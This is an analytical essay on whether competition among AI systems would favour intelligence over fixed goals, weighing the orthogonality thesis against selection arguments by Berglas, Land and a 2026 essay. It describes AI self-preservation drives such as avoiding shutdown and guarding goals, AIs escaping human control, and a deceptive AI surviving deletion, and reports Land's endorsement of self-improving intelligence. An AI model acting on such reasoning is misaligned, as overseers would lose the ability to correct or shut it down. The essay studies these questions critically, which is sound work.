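# Would competition among AI systems select for intelligence over fixed goals?

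## What does the argument claim, and what does it borrow from evolution?

Some writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) expect that systems far more capable than people will one day act largely on their own. A common view is that each system would keep pursuing whatever goal its makers gave it or it acquired by accident in training. Other writers think this view leaves out competition. They argue that if many systems with different goals competed for the same machines and electricity, some goals would help the systems that held them and others would hinder them. Eventually only the helpful goals would remain, much as natural selection leaves only the plants and animals that can survive and reproduce. In the boldest version of the argument, the only goal left is the growth of intelligence itself.

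In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many AI systems exist, and their goals differ.
2. These systems compete for hardware, energy and money, all of which are in limited supply.
3. Systems copy themselves or build successors, which inherit their goals with some variation.
4. Some goals make their holders better competitors than other goals do.
5. Systems with those goals therefore gain ground, generation after generation, until they hold nearly everything.
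6. The goals that prevail in this way are the ones that serve intelligence.

The first five steps describe selection in general, and they would hold even if the winning goal were thrift or a love of hiding. The claim that the winning goals "serve intelligence" appears only in the last step, so a reader can accept the earlier steps and still doubt the conclusion. The phrase is also ambiguous. It could mean only that the winning goals don't hinder intelligence, or that the winners want intelligence for its own sake, and much of the dispute depends on which meaning a writer has in mind.

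### Goals, intelligence and the paperclip maximiser

The stock example in this debate is an imaginary AI whose only aim is to produce as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, mentions it alongside a system that wants only to count the grains of sand on a particular island. Paperclips are the first AI's final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake. If it buys a steel mill, owning the mill is an instrumental goal, which it would drop as soon as it found a way to get more paperclips without the mill. Its final goal is also a fixed goal, meaning that it stays the same as the AI grows more capable, so a paperclip maximiser would still want paperclips after learning quantum physics.

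The selection argument doesn't require a machine to have feelings or an inner life. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2026) notes that readers can take all his talk of an AI's goals and fears as metaphor, since a capable system pursuing an objective will act as if it had them. The selection argument can be read the same way, because a system's success in competition depends on what it does.

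The example relies on the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The two are "orthogonal" in the sense that, if they were the perpendicular axes of a graph, nearly every point would be a possible agent. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, so on this definition the paperclip maximiser could become extremely intelligent without finding any reason to stop making paperclips. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

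Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. On the weak form, at least one possible design is a paperclip maximiser. On the strong form, such an agent also needs no special twist or inefficiency, and is as workable as the task of making paperclips. Both forms are about which designs can exist, while the selection argument is about which would last.

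A second idea, the basic drives, explains why a system with so odd a goal might behave in familiar ways. The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, later sorted these into groups, and the paperclip maximiser can illustrate each:

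- Self-protection. A system that someone has switched off makes no more paperclips, so it has a reason to avoid the switch. It has a similar reason to guard its goal, since a later version of itself that wanted staples would make fewer paperclips.
- Resources. More steel, money and computing power mean more paperclips.
- Efficiency. A better way of bending wire costs something once and pays off for as long as the system runs.
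- Self-improvement. A system that reasons better will make better decisions about paperclips, including decisions about how to improve itself further.

Bostrom gives a similar list, which he calls convergent instrumental goals. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to fill out a tax return, he notes, but nobody has a drive to do it. He also qualifies the goal that matters most here, intelligence. Acquiring it takes time, storage and processing, so an agent that can rely on good advice from others may prefer to have less of it.

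These drives pose two problems for the selection argument. If nearly every system seeks resources and better reasoning whatever its final goal, final goals may have little effect on which systems win. And if nearly every system protects its final goal from change, copies will inherit goals with hardly any variation, so selection can act only on differences among the original systems. Defenders of the argument must argue that at least one of these tendencies is weaker in practice than Omohundro's reasoning suggests.

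### What natural selection requires

The evolutionary half of the argument rests on three conditions that the biologist Lewontin (1970) set out in *The Units of Selection*. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, considers Lewontin's summary perhaps the most commonly cited on the subject. The conditions are that members of a population differ from one another (variation), that members of different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and that parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). The population evolves while all three hold.

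Lewontin's conditions allow any mechanism of inheritance, including a cultural one, so they do not depend on genes. He applied them to molecules, cells, whole populations and species. They are general enough to extend to software, though whether AI systems meet them is a separate question. Lewontin was wary of easy extensions, and complained that biologists widely accepted selection on units other than the individual organism with almost no direct evidence of it.

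Fitness here means the rate at which a type leaves copies or gains resources relative to its rivals. In test-tube experiments that Lewontin describes, Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let strands of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, copy themselves with the help of an enzyme. When a substance that interfered with copying was present, the original strand took 4.1 minutes to double in number, and a resistant mutant took 2.0. After 8.2 minutes, one original strand would have become four, and one mutant strand about seventeen. Without the substance, both types doubled every minute, and the mutant had no advantage. Fitness therefore depends on the surroundings as well as on the type, and a goal that helps an AI in one kind of competition might not help it in another.

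The arithmetic behind such cases is short. If two types grow at constant rates *a* and *b*, the ratio of their numbers after time *t* is

ratio at time *t* = starting ratio × e^((*a* − *b*)*t*)

When *a* is larger than *b*, even slightly, the ratio grows without limit. The argument therefore relies on long stretches of time, over which a small but persistent handicap produces a large ratio.

The limited supply of hardware, energy and money matters chiefly to the claim that losing goals vanish. Lewontin points out that selection occurs even between two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use, provided that they divide at different speeds. The slower strain's share of the population shrinks while its numbers keep rising. Paperclip maximisers in a world of unlimited hardware could likewise dwindle to a tiny minority and still make more paperclips every year. A shrinking share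 means shrinking numbers, and eventually disappearance, only when the total supply stops growing.

Lewontin also discusses a theorem of the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, which in its simple form reads

d*W*/d*t* = Var(*W*)

where *W* on the left is the average fitness of a population and Var(*W*) is the variance in fitness among its members. The equation fails in several situations, for instance where a type's fitness depends on how common it is, but Lewontin accepts its qualitative lesson: the variation in fitness limits the speed of evolution. For the argument about AI, the variation that counts is the part that comes from goals. A population of AI systems might differ enormously in fitness because some have better chips or better algorithms, and this would put no pressure on their goals at all.

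### Selection within a lineage and among species

Writers who make the argument mostly appeal to natural selection and less often make comparisons with whole species. In the post *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Berglas imagines several paperclip-making superintelligences, one of which loses its goal through a random error and keeps only a tendency to go on existing. Because it no longer spends resources on useless paperclips, it slowly displaces the others, as a mutant spreads through a population.

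Biologists separate that process from two others, and the same distinctions apply to AI. A lineage is a line of systems in which later members inherit traits from earlier ones. Selection within a lineage changes the mix of types inside it, as when less devoted copies of a paperclip maximiser crowd out more devoted ones. Speciation splits one lineage into separate ones that no longer exchange heritable material. Two branches of the paperclip maximiser might stop sharing code and adapt to different work without harming each other. Selection among species occurs when some lineages that have already separated die out while others persist and split again. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, suggest treating such splitting as the way species reproduce.

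Selection among species can be hard to distinguish from the combined effect of competition between individuals. Hermida and Okasha give a hypothetical example in which grey squirrels forage better than red ones and the red species dies out. Biologists call this sorting, because contests between individual squirrels explain the outcome. Species selection in the strict sense requires a trait of the species as a whole. The palaeontologist Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, gives geographic range as an example. If paperclip maximisers disappeared because each lost its own contests, as in Berglas's story, that would be sorting. If they disappeared because they all depended on the same steel supplier, the cause would be the narrowness of the line as a whole.

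The comparison with species is still useful, first because it shows why the separateness of lineages matters. *Do the “big four” orders of insects comprise evolutionarily significant higher taxa* explains that species evolve largely independently because few or no genes pass between them and because each faces the pressures of its own way of life. If AI lineages were that separate, a better planning method would stay in the lineage where it arose, along with that lineage's goal. Even a goal such as making paperclips could then spread merely because it came with the method, just as Jablonski describes one trait multiplying among species because of another trait's success. Berglas, however, doubts that AI systems would stay separate. He expects them to exchange components much as bacteria exchange fragments of DNA, until it hardly makes sense to count them as distinct. A paperclip maximiser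 could then adopt a rival's planning method without adopting the rival's goal.

Species also have niches, the resources and conditions they depend on. Two species that live on different resources need not drive each other out, so even if some goals make AI systems more competitive, other goals will vanish only if the systems depend on the same resources. Extinction is also harder to reverse than a decline. A rare type can recover when conditions change, but once the last system with a certain goal is gone, someone has to create that goal again.

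Lewontin also expected selection among populations and species to be slower than selection among individuals, because a population usually lasts for many individual lifetimes. The exception is when the environment changes rapidly. He mentions rats and mice, which were once rare but happened to be suited to human settlements. They multiplied enormously, while wild relatives that could not leave their old habitats nearly went extinct.

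### Three conclusions that need separate support

The last step of the argument can mean any of the following:

- Competition favours capable systems, whatever they want.
- Competition favours goals that do not hinder capability.
- Competition favours systems that want intelligence as a final goal.

The case for the claim about capable systems is straightforward. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, observes that rivals in both markets and nature gain by exploiting irrational behaviour. A paperclip maximiser with circular preferences, for example, might pay a small fee to swap steel for wire, wire for tin, and tin for steel again. A trader could repeat these swaps until the maximiser ran out of money. Competition puts a system with such preferences at a disadvantage, whatever its goal.

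The boldest conclusion is the one about wanting intelligence for its own sake. The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* defends a claim of this sort, namely that goals which run through intelligence have "a systematic Darwinian advantage". (Berglas's winner wants only to exist.)

An example with invented numbers shows why this does not follow from the success of capable systems. Three AI systems start with 100 machines each. The first wants paperclips this year and spends half its income on them, so its stock of machines grows by 5 per cent a year. The second wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run, so for now it puts all its income into research and expansion, and its stock grows by 10 per cent a year. The third wants intelligence for its own sake and does the same as the second. After fifty years the first system has about 1,150 machines and the others have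 about 11,700 each. Competition has favoured capability and worked against a goal that got in the way of it. But it has not favoured wanting intelligence over wanting paperclips, because the second and third systems did the same things for those fifty years. Arbital similarly argues that a paperclip maximiser can do research well without valuing it, as long as it understands that knowledge will lead to paperclips.

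A defender of the stronger conclusion has to add that wanting intelligence for its own sake brings some further advantage. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* concedes that a system can behave curiously without having curiosity as a final goal. It suggests that the advantage lies in avoiding the effort of keeping a goal like "paperclips" intact while the system's whole picture of the world changes. Valuing intelligence for its own sake may also have disadvantages. Bostrom sees no general reason for an agent to seek forms of intelligence that are useless for its goals, but a system that valued intelligence itself would have such a reason, and might use machines for brilliant work that gave it no competitive advantage.

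Even a small difference would matter eventually. If the patient system's attachment to paperclips lowered its annual growth rate by a tenth of a percentage point, its rival would be ten times as large after roughly 2,500 years, provided that the gap persisted and nothing else affected their relative sizes.

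## Who has made the argument, and what does each author say is selected?

Three versions of the argument have circulated on blogs and forums, and they differ on what competition selects for. Anthony Berglas, who posted his version in 2014 while finishing a book on thinking machines, says that it selects for existence. The philosopher Nick Land says that it selects for intelligence that keeps improving itself. The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* draws on Land and says that it favors goals that "natively route through intelligence". All three rely on reasoning alone, without a mathematical model or an experiment.

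### Berglas: one goal, to exist

In *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Berglas argues that every agent has a single "super goal", to exist in a competitive world, and that everything else it does is a means to that. Most writers on AI instead treat survival as an instrumental goal, so that a paperclip maximiser survives in order to make paperclips. In Berglas's examples, an apple tree makes juicy apples because people then look after apple trees, and an AI makes paperclips because the people who built it would otherwise switch it off.

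On this account selection has already begun, with people doing the selecting. Software projects compete for money and programmers, and while some attract both and grow, others fade away. Berglas compares them to domestic animals: a horse should be fast and a pig should be fat, or their owners will have no reason to keep breeding them. While people stay in charge, an AI's goals follow from what people will pay for. (Dan Hendrycks, a researcher on AI safety, later built a fuller argument on competition among developers.)

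Berglas argues that once people lose control, the AI gets nothing in return for making paperclips, and the work becomes an overhead. One of several paperclip makers then loses its goal by accident and slowly displaces the others. He compares an initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point. A skilled person can keep it upright for a long time, but eventually a puff of wind tips it over, and it never stands up again by itself.

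Berglas needs a separate argument to show that competition favours intelligence. He says that an AI's mind consists of components, such as a theorem prover, that it can replace one at a time. In his account, an AI that designs better components for itself becomes more intelligent. This helps it acquire more and better hardware, which lets it do more design work. AIs that don't do the same lose their machines, until the only ones left are good at becoming more intelligent.

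Berglas acknowledges that when an AI rewrites its own mind, the old version stops running, so for a system whose only goal is to exist, self-improvement looks like suicide. He answers that Atlantic salmon die soon after producing offspring, and salmon still exist. In the same way, AIs that rewrote themselves would displace AIs that refused to. This explains which lineages last, but it undermines his claim that an AI's super goal would be to exist. A system with that goal might well refuse the rewrite, and would then lose to one that accepted it.

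Berglas uses the word "goal" ambiguously, both for what a system tries to do and for whatever has kept systems of its type around. When a reader asked whether a rock has the goal of existing, he replied that a rock is passive, whereas a worm, or rather its genes, can produce offspring like itself and so does have that goal, even without intelligence. In that sense every living thing aims to exist, but this does not help predict what a particular AI will do. The reasoning supports a more exact claim, made by another commenter on the post, that artificial agents will tend towards survival values if selection acts on them for long enough and nothing else interferes. Even then, survival values would be a minimum, and agents could add others. Some people, for example, choose celibacy or die for strangers. Berglas accepted these examples but replied that such behaviour is rare.

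Berglas's account of the accident has a similar weakness. In it, the paperclip maker loses its goal and falls back on "the intrinsic goal of existing". If the usual account is right, the machine has no such goal. It protected itself and hoarded hardware only to make paperclips, so after losing that goal it would have no reason to do either. Berglas could fix this by supposing many accidents instead of one. Most would leave machines that did nothing and soon lost their hardware, but a few might remove the paperclip goal and leave the survival behavior intact, and those machines could spread. That would be a respectable Darwinian argument, but it requires many copies and a steady supply of faults.

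Readers on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, disliked the post. Its score fell to −13, with 24 per cent of votes positive, which one reader calculated as 6 votes for and 19 against. A critic called it long and full of unsupported statements, and much of the length did come from extracts from the book. A more sympathetic reader thought the main point valid if AIs do not automatically prevent their values from changing, and if "goal" means only what biologists mean by it when they talk about genes.

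In the comments, Berglas fell back on a similar claim. He wrote that if there are several AIs and their goals are at all unstable, those with the goals best suited to existence will be the ones that exist, and "that much is a tautology". This claim doesn't involve intelligence. He added that it is unclear which goals are best suited to existence, and that friendliness towards other AIs might be among them.

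### Land: the means becomes the end

Land argues directly that competition selects for intelligence. Williams (2013), in *Escape Velocities*, describes him as the key figure in a revival of interest in "accelerationism", a label that the critic Benjamin Noys coined for thinkers who hoped to break through capitalism's limits by turning capitalism against itself. Land's posts on AI appeared around 2013 on his now-defunct blog, *Xenosystems*. jessicata (2024), in *Book review*, recommends starting with the book that collects them. Land welcomes the outcome he describes, and he moves freely between predicting it and recommending it.

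The argument of his post "Against Orthogonality", with some help from neighbouring posts, has five steps:

1. Almost any final goal requires the basic drives, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis accept this.
2. In nature, final values have only ever arisen when an instrumental value outgrew its original purpose.
3. The basic drives are therefore the only real purposes there are.
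4. The greatest of them is the improvement of intelligence, because it makes every other pursuit more effective.
5. An intelligence devoted to its own improvement will outcompete one that serves some outside goal, so competition selects for it.

Land takes the drives from Omohundro but drops the goals that Omohundro uses to explain them. Omohundro (2008) imagines a builder who tries to make an AI that doesn't want to improve itself, perhaps by giving it a "revulsion" to changing its own code. The AI would still look for a way to get the same benefits without triggering the revulsion, for example by building another system. The drive is hard to remove because improvement would help the AI meet the goals it already has, and this is the only reason the AI wants to improve.

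Land justifies this with his claim about nature. Pollack quotes the passage in *Of Machines and Monkeys* and thinks it may be true that final values arise in nature only through the "hypertrophy", or overgrowth, of instrumental ones. On a purely naturalistic view, love, loyalty and justice grew out of behaviour that helped our ancestors pass on their genes. Land also claims that searching for purposes outside nature has no prospect of success. Pollack calls this a statement of faith, because Land cannot know it. Pollack wants to leave room for God, but he also has a reply that doesn't depend on religion. If the world contains no higher purpose, he is free to choose his own, and he might choose to love his neighbour.

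Pollack's examples also count against Land's conclusion in a way he doesn't mention. If love, loyalty and justice all began as means and became ends, the process Land describes has produced many final values, and several have little to do with intelligence. It might do the same among machines, so Land needs some reason why competition would keep only one final value.

### The Gandhi pill

He comes closest to giving that reason in "Will-to-Think", which is partly about a story in which Gandhi is offered a pill. In the usual version, the pill would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't now want people to die and can see that taking it would lead to deaths. The story illustrates why an agent would protect its final goals.

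Land's version of the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but Gandhi is warned that it might also change what he wants, perhaps radically. He can't find out in advance how, because only someone who has taken the pill can think the change through. Land sees a plain yes-or-no choice that depends on whether Gandhi trusts anything above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing. Land thinks it is self-contradictory to say that he does, and he believes, based on history, that people cannot keep up such a refusal.

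The choice is less stark than that. Gandhi could look for a gentler pill, or first spend a few years working out which changes to his values he would count as corrections and which as corruption. He could also treat the offer as an ordinary gamble. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the pill would make him ten times as effective, and that if his values did change he would work just as effectively against non-violence. If the probability of such a change is *p*, the good he can expect to do, by his present standards, is

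10 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p* = 10 − 20*p*

If he refuses, the figure is 1. He should therefore take the pill when *p* is below 45 per cent and refuse it when *p* is above that. A Gandhi who took it for that reason would be acting on his devotion to non-violence, and wouldn't have to believe that intelligence matters more.

The disagreement about the pill continues an older dispute about reason and desire. Bostrom compares his orthogonality thesis with David Hume's theory that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. Land objects to treating reason as a means of satisfying desires that come from somewhere else, because thinking changes what people want. Thinking often does change people's desires, but it need not make them want more intelligence.

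Land adds that anyone who considers whether to follow the will to think has already decided to follow it. This proves little, since a person can think hard about whether to go to bed and then go to bed. No objection could count against the argument either, because every objection takes thought. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), an openly polemical lecture, makes a similar but broader complaint about a position that "immunizes itself against reasons".

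Land's tougher answer is to ask who will win. Suppose a thousand Gandhis are each offered ten pills in turn, and each pill doubles the taker's abilities and may alter his values. Some refuse the first pill, and others stop after the third or fourth because their new values make them refuse the next. Those who take all ten end up 1,024 times as capable as those who took none. Whatever else they want, all of them were willing to take the next pill each time.

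This is recognisably selection, and the pill story is more persuasive as a contest among many Gandhis than as a dilemma for one. But the contest selects for willingness to take the risk. The winners might include a Gandhi who took every pill out of curiosity and one who took them all for the sake of non-violence and was lucky enough to keep his values.

### From useful to wanted

Land calls the intelligence at the end of this process Pythia, after the priestess who gave the oracles at Delphi. In "Pythia Unbound" he responds to a cautionary tale about an oracle, an AI designed only to answer questions, by siding with the AI, though he offers more attitude than argument. He explains Pythia's role more clearly in "Will-to-Think", where he argues that people need Pythia to get whatever they consistently want, and so Pythia is what they really want.

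Here Land moves from "useful to every agent" to "wanted for its own sake", but the second doesn't follow logically from the first. Pollack gives everyday examples of instrumental goals. Someone who wants to drive to Akron, Ohio, has to get a car, and someone who wants to read *Hamlet* has to learn to read. Needing a car doesn't mean the driver never really wanted to reach Akron. If a million people had a million different destinations and all needed cars, each would still want a car only as a way to get there.

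Land's best reply would be that competition acts on what systems do, whatever their reasons. A paperclip maximiser that spends thousands of years growing before it makes paperclips uses its drives constantly during that time. A copy with a damaged drive for research or resources falls behind and disappears. But a copy with a damaged attachment to paperclips would keep up, because that attachment would have no effect on how it competed. Berglas's phrase "use it or lose it" fits this case. Errors could accumulate in the unused goal until, in some lines of descent, only the drives remained. Those descendants would pursue as an end what their ancestor had pursued as a means, as Land's remark about nature would lead one to expect.

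This mechanism is real and doesn't depend on the bad inference, but it works only if copying errors are fairly common and the maximiser fails to detect and correct them. A copying error might change a goal of making paperclips into a goal of making staples as easily as it might delete it, and the new goal wouldn't harm its holder either, provided the holder was willing to postpone pursuing it. After long enough, the population might have excellent drives and many different final goals. To show that competition would instead produce a population whose only final goal is intelligence, Land would have to show that every other final goal makes its holder less competitive, even when the holder is prepared to wait.

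### The 2026 essay: goals that run through intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* attempts part of that task, and is more careful than Berglas or Land about what it claims. It accepts that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it and that very strange minds are possible. It rejects only the expectation that an AI able to reflect on itself and repeatedly improve itself would stay bound to some thin goal that emerged in its training. It argues that competition selects for agents whose goals by their nature require intelligence, keeping options open and a fuller picture of the world. It limits this claim to agents that survive, improve themselves and compete in rich environments.

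The essay argues partly from competition. It cites the effort of keeping a fixed goal intact and the range of problems intelligence can solve. A claw or a shell solves one local problem, whereas intelligence is "fitness across niches", because an intelligent creature can work out a new solution when the problem changes. The essay argues that a system filling the universe with identical paperclips would have stopped improving, and better systems would then overrun it.

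However, "fitness across niches" is an ability that a paperclip maximiser could also have, so selecting for it would give no advantage to a system that values intelligence for its own sake. The essay partly acknowledges this, and replies that competition also tests whether a system's motives hold up under reflection and in unforeseen circumstances. It then concludes that valuing intelligence for its own sake is not "just another arbitrary payload". That conclusion requires a love of intelligence to hold up better under reflection than a love of paperclips, which the essay never shows.

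The rest of its case concerns change inside a single mind, which could happen without any competitors. The essay argues that a mind's goals broaden as its understanding grows, and it uses people as evidence. An urge to explore the next valley became an effort to map the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. A desire for status led to rockets and abstract mathematics. A critic might say that a rocket is still only a primitive display of status, made with modern equipment. The essay replies that this supports its argument, because the old urge is no longer directed at its original, literal object.

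These examples show goals broadening, but they don't show them converging on intelligence. The essay mentions that people invent birth control, build monasteries and ruin their lives over chess. Founding a monastery is far from anything evolution rewarded, and it did not make the founders stronger competitors. If AI systems' goals broadened in this way, some systems might become worse competitors, and selection would then work against the change that reflection had produced. The essay treats reflection and competition as pushing in the same direction, but gives no argument that they must.

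Unlike the other two, the essay lists the findings that would count against it:

- Increasingly capable models perfectly preserve their literal training targets while their picture of the world changes in major ways.
- Self-modifying systems naturally protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards a general widening of their options.
- Agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments.
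- Reflection does not tend to unsettle parochial goals, whether in people or in AIs.
- A single dominant system locks in a thin goal before any relevant selection can act on it. (The essay says that its view would then be much less comforting, even if it held in the long run.)

The essay deserves credit for the list, but most of it concerns what happens within one mind or one dominant system. Only the contest between intelligence-seekers and agents with narrow targets would directly test a Darwinian advantage, and it needs a better comparison. If intelligence-seekers beat agents that made paperclips from the first day, that would show only that using resources early is a handicap. A more informative test would compare an agent that wants intelligence for its own sake with one that wants paperclips but is willing to delay making them.

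The condition about training targets has a different fault. It requires perfect preservation, which few systems achieve, so almost any change in a goal would leave the essay's view unrefuted. For example, a goal that changed from making paperclips to making small metal fasteners would not be perfectly preserved, but it would be no closer to intelligence. One commenter who thought the essay sounded right had some trouble stating its claim concretely enough to bet on.

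The essay's prediction is also weaker than its main claim. The essay predicts that the winners will "route more and more of their behavior through intelligence enhancement", because whatever they want depends on the machinery for getting it. A patient paperclip maximiser would do the same. But the main claim is that if AI systems are drawn towards any ultimate goal, that goal is "intelligence optimization itself", which is not the paperclip maximiser's goal. The prediction could therefore come true repeatedly without showing whether the main claim is right.

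### Cases on which the versions disagree

A small program might copy itself using few resources, hide on forgotten servers and never improve. If it lasted for a million years, it would be a complete success by the standard of Berglas's super goal, although he expects more intelligent systems to take such a program's hardware. For Land, it would be a counterexample, because an intelligence devoted to its own improvement should have displaced it. It would also count against the 2026 essay's argument if it had survived in a rich and competitive environment.

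Suppose an AI system works constantly on making itself more intelligent but neglects to defend its power supply, and a less intelligent system cuts off its electricity. The first system loses even though it has the purpose that Land ranks highest. This outcome is consistent with Berglas's argument that things that are bad at existing cease to exist. His version is hard to refute because it comes close to defining the winners as whatever survives. Land and the 2026 essay also predict what the winners will be like, so evidence about real competition could show them to be wrong.

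## Would the argument, if sound, refute the orthogonality thesis?

The orthogonality thesis as Bostrom stated it would still be true even if Berglas, Land and the 2026 essay were right about competition and no paperclip maximisers remained after long enough. The thesis is a claim about which agents could exist, and an agent that dies out is still a possible agent, just as the dodo is still a possible bird. The argument therefore wouldn't establish the claim in Berglas's title, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, if the thesis is taken in Bostrom's sense.

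### What defenders of the thesis claim

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a philosophical defence of the orthogonality thesis, Armstrong begins by admitting that the thesis is false if taken literally. Like Bostrom, he makes an exception for an agent that wants to be less capable, and he doubts that such an agent could have become intelligent. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals too unwieldy to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to check. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

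He adds that he will not try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense". His claim is about which states are possible, so it contains no prediction about how an agent's goals would change as it grew or which agents would outlast others.

The restricted thesis also excludes wanting more intelligence for its own sake, the goal that Land expects to prevail, because that goal refers to the agent's intelligence. This doesn't help Land, because to refute the restricted thesis he would need to find an ordinary goal, such as making paperclips, that no highly intelligent agent could have.

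According to Armstrong, anyone who rejects the thesis must believe that, for some goal, a human society would fail to build an efficient machine with that goal even if it spent a million years and huge resources trying. They must also believe that no pattern of rewards could train such a machine and that no evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce one. Berglas does not believe anything this strong. His story begins with several paperclip-making superintelligences, so it assumes what the thesis asserts.

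Arbital makes the same point by contrasting the thesis with what it calls "inevitablist" theses. One example is the claim that any AI, however its makers build it, will pursue only its own survival as a final end. Another is that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on that goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life. These claims contradict the thesis because they are about every AI, and the thesis requires only one exception. Berglas's statement that every agent has the single super goal of existing is close to the first claim. But his argument from selection can't establish it, because selection can remove agents with other goals only if such agents are possible.

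Armstrong considers the view, which he calls convergence, that all superintelligences designed by people would end up with one of a small set of goals. He asks why we should expect this if designers will miss the goals they aim for, since accidents and faulty code might just as well scatter the results over a wider range. The selection argument is better placed to explain convergence, because competition could then eliminate most of the scattered goals. But only the surviving systems would converge, and designers could still build a paperclip maximiser.

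### When losing would count against the thesis

The strong form of the thesis is easier to refute, because it rules out any special inefficiency in a paperclip maximiser. According to Arbital, the strong form would be wrong if an agent had trouble working out how to keep wanting paperclips, or how to build a successor that wanted them, and agents with some other goal did not have the same trouble.

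Whether a defeat counts against the strong form therefore depends on its cause. A paperclip maximiser that loses because it used its steel for paperclips this year is no evidence against the strong form, since it reasoned perfectly well and got what it wanted. It would be a serious problem for the strong form if the maximiser lost because keeping its goal intact used up thought that its rivals could devote to research. The 2026 essay claims that fixed goals cause this second kind of disadvantage.

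Whether the argument would refute the thesis depends on how large a disadvantage the thesis allows. In the comments on Arbital's entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the thesis's best-known defenders, proposed that it is true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equal resources, and have about equal technology. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the gap would shrink towards zero as systems became more sophisticated. He thought the thesis's supporters were far too confident, and one way he could imagine it failing was that systems which simply want to reproduce and expand their influence have a fundamental advantage.

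By Yudkowsky's standard, the thesis could be true of a type of agent that was steadily falling behind its rivals. Suppose, using invented growth rates, that the 5 per cent shortfall meant the agent grew by 9.5 per cent a year while a rival grew by 10 per cent. If they started at the same size, the rival would be nearly ten times as large after 500 years. The thesis and the selection argument would then both be right about these two agents.

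### Possible goals and likely goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* acknowledges most of this and separates two claims. Logical orthogonality is the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is among the minds that could be designed. Empirical orthogonality is the claim that arbitrary and rather stupid goals remain a plausible end point when people run realistic training and the systems then modify themselves and compete. The essay accepts the first claim entirely and disputes only the second.

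One reader objected in the comments that defenders of the thesis had never claimed the empirical version. The reader said that both the weak and the strong form describe the constraints on someone who designs a mind from scratch with a deep understanding of intelligence. Growing minds in a competitive environment is different, the reader argued, and would naturally make some goals more likely than others. The essay's author replied that the strong thesis says intelligence and goals are orthogonal, and that he was disputing this claim.

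The objector has the stronger case on the definition. Arbital describes the thesis as a claim about "the logical design space of possible cognitive agents", and even its strong form concerns how well an agent could work. It doesn't predict how many such agents will exist. Arbital's list of counterarguments does include a heading for selection, but the entry contains only a note about what was planned for it. The essay's title uses the word "strong" for a claim that matches neither of the two forms Arbital defines.

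However, people who rely on the thesis have not always kept to the definition. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, reports two small polls of its readers. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. Both polls are weak evidence. Some people in the first may have meant only that neither intelligence nor goals strictly implies the other, and an early comment on the second probably put people off the statistical answer. The post's author guesses that between 20 and 80 per cent of effective altruists who know the thesis read it as a claim of independence. Even if the figure is only 20 per cent, the essay is arguing against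 a view that some people hold.

The better reply to the objection is that arguments for AI risk often need the empirical claim, whatever it is called. If at least one possible design wants paperclips, the chance that the first very capable AI wants something similar could still be one in two or one in a billion. Someone deciding how much effort to put into prevention needs to know which is nearer the truth. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that the papers by Bostrom and Armstrong provide almost no evidence about this, because they mostly argue that such an AI is possible. An argument about which goals competition favours at least bears on how likely such an AI is.

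Whether such selection affects the risk depends on when it happens. If competition among free-running AIs eliminates paperclip maximisers over ten thousand years, it won't protect people who encounter one in the first decade. Selection by developers would come earlier. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that if AI developed very slowly, and people deleted systems that tried to do harmful things, there would be evolutionary pressure towards friendliness. The commenter adds the condition that the AI is not deceptive, which is important because a system that hid its aims would survive the deletions.

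Refuting empirical orthogonality would not in itself be good news. The 2026 essay accepts that the winning AI systems might be indifferent to whether people survive. If it is right, people should worry more about an AI that would take their power stations for its research than about one that pursues paperclips.

### Taylor's middle position

Jessica Taylor, who reviewed Land's book under the name jessicata, argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that learning changes the concepts in which an agent's goals are framed, so it is too simple to treat a goal as something the agent either keeps or loses, as we have so far. She thinks the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is false, and so is what she calls the Diagonality Thesis, that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. She formulated the Diagonality Thesis on Land's behalf because she could find no exact statement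 of it in his writing.

Her most intuitive argument starts from an agent's ontology, meaning its ideas about what kinds of thing exist. Any goal must use some of these ideas. As the agent learns, it revises them and may then have to restate the goal.

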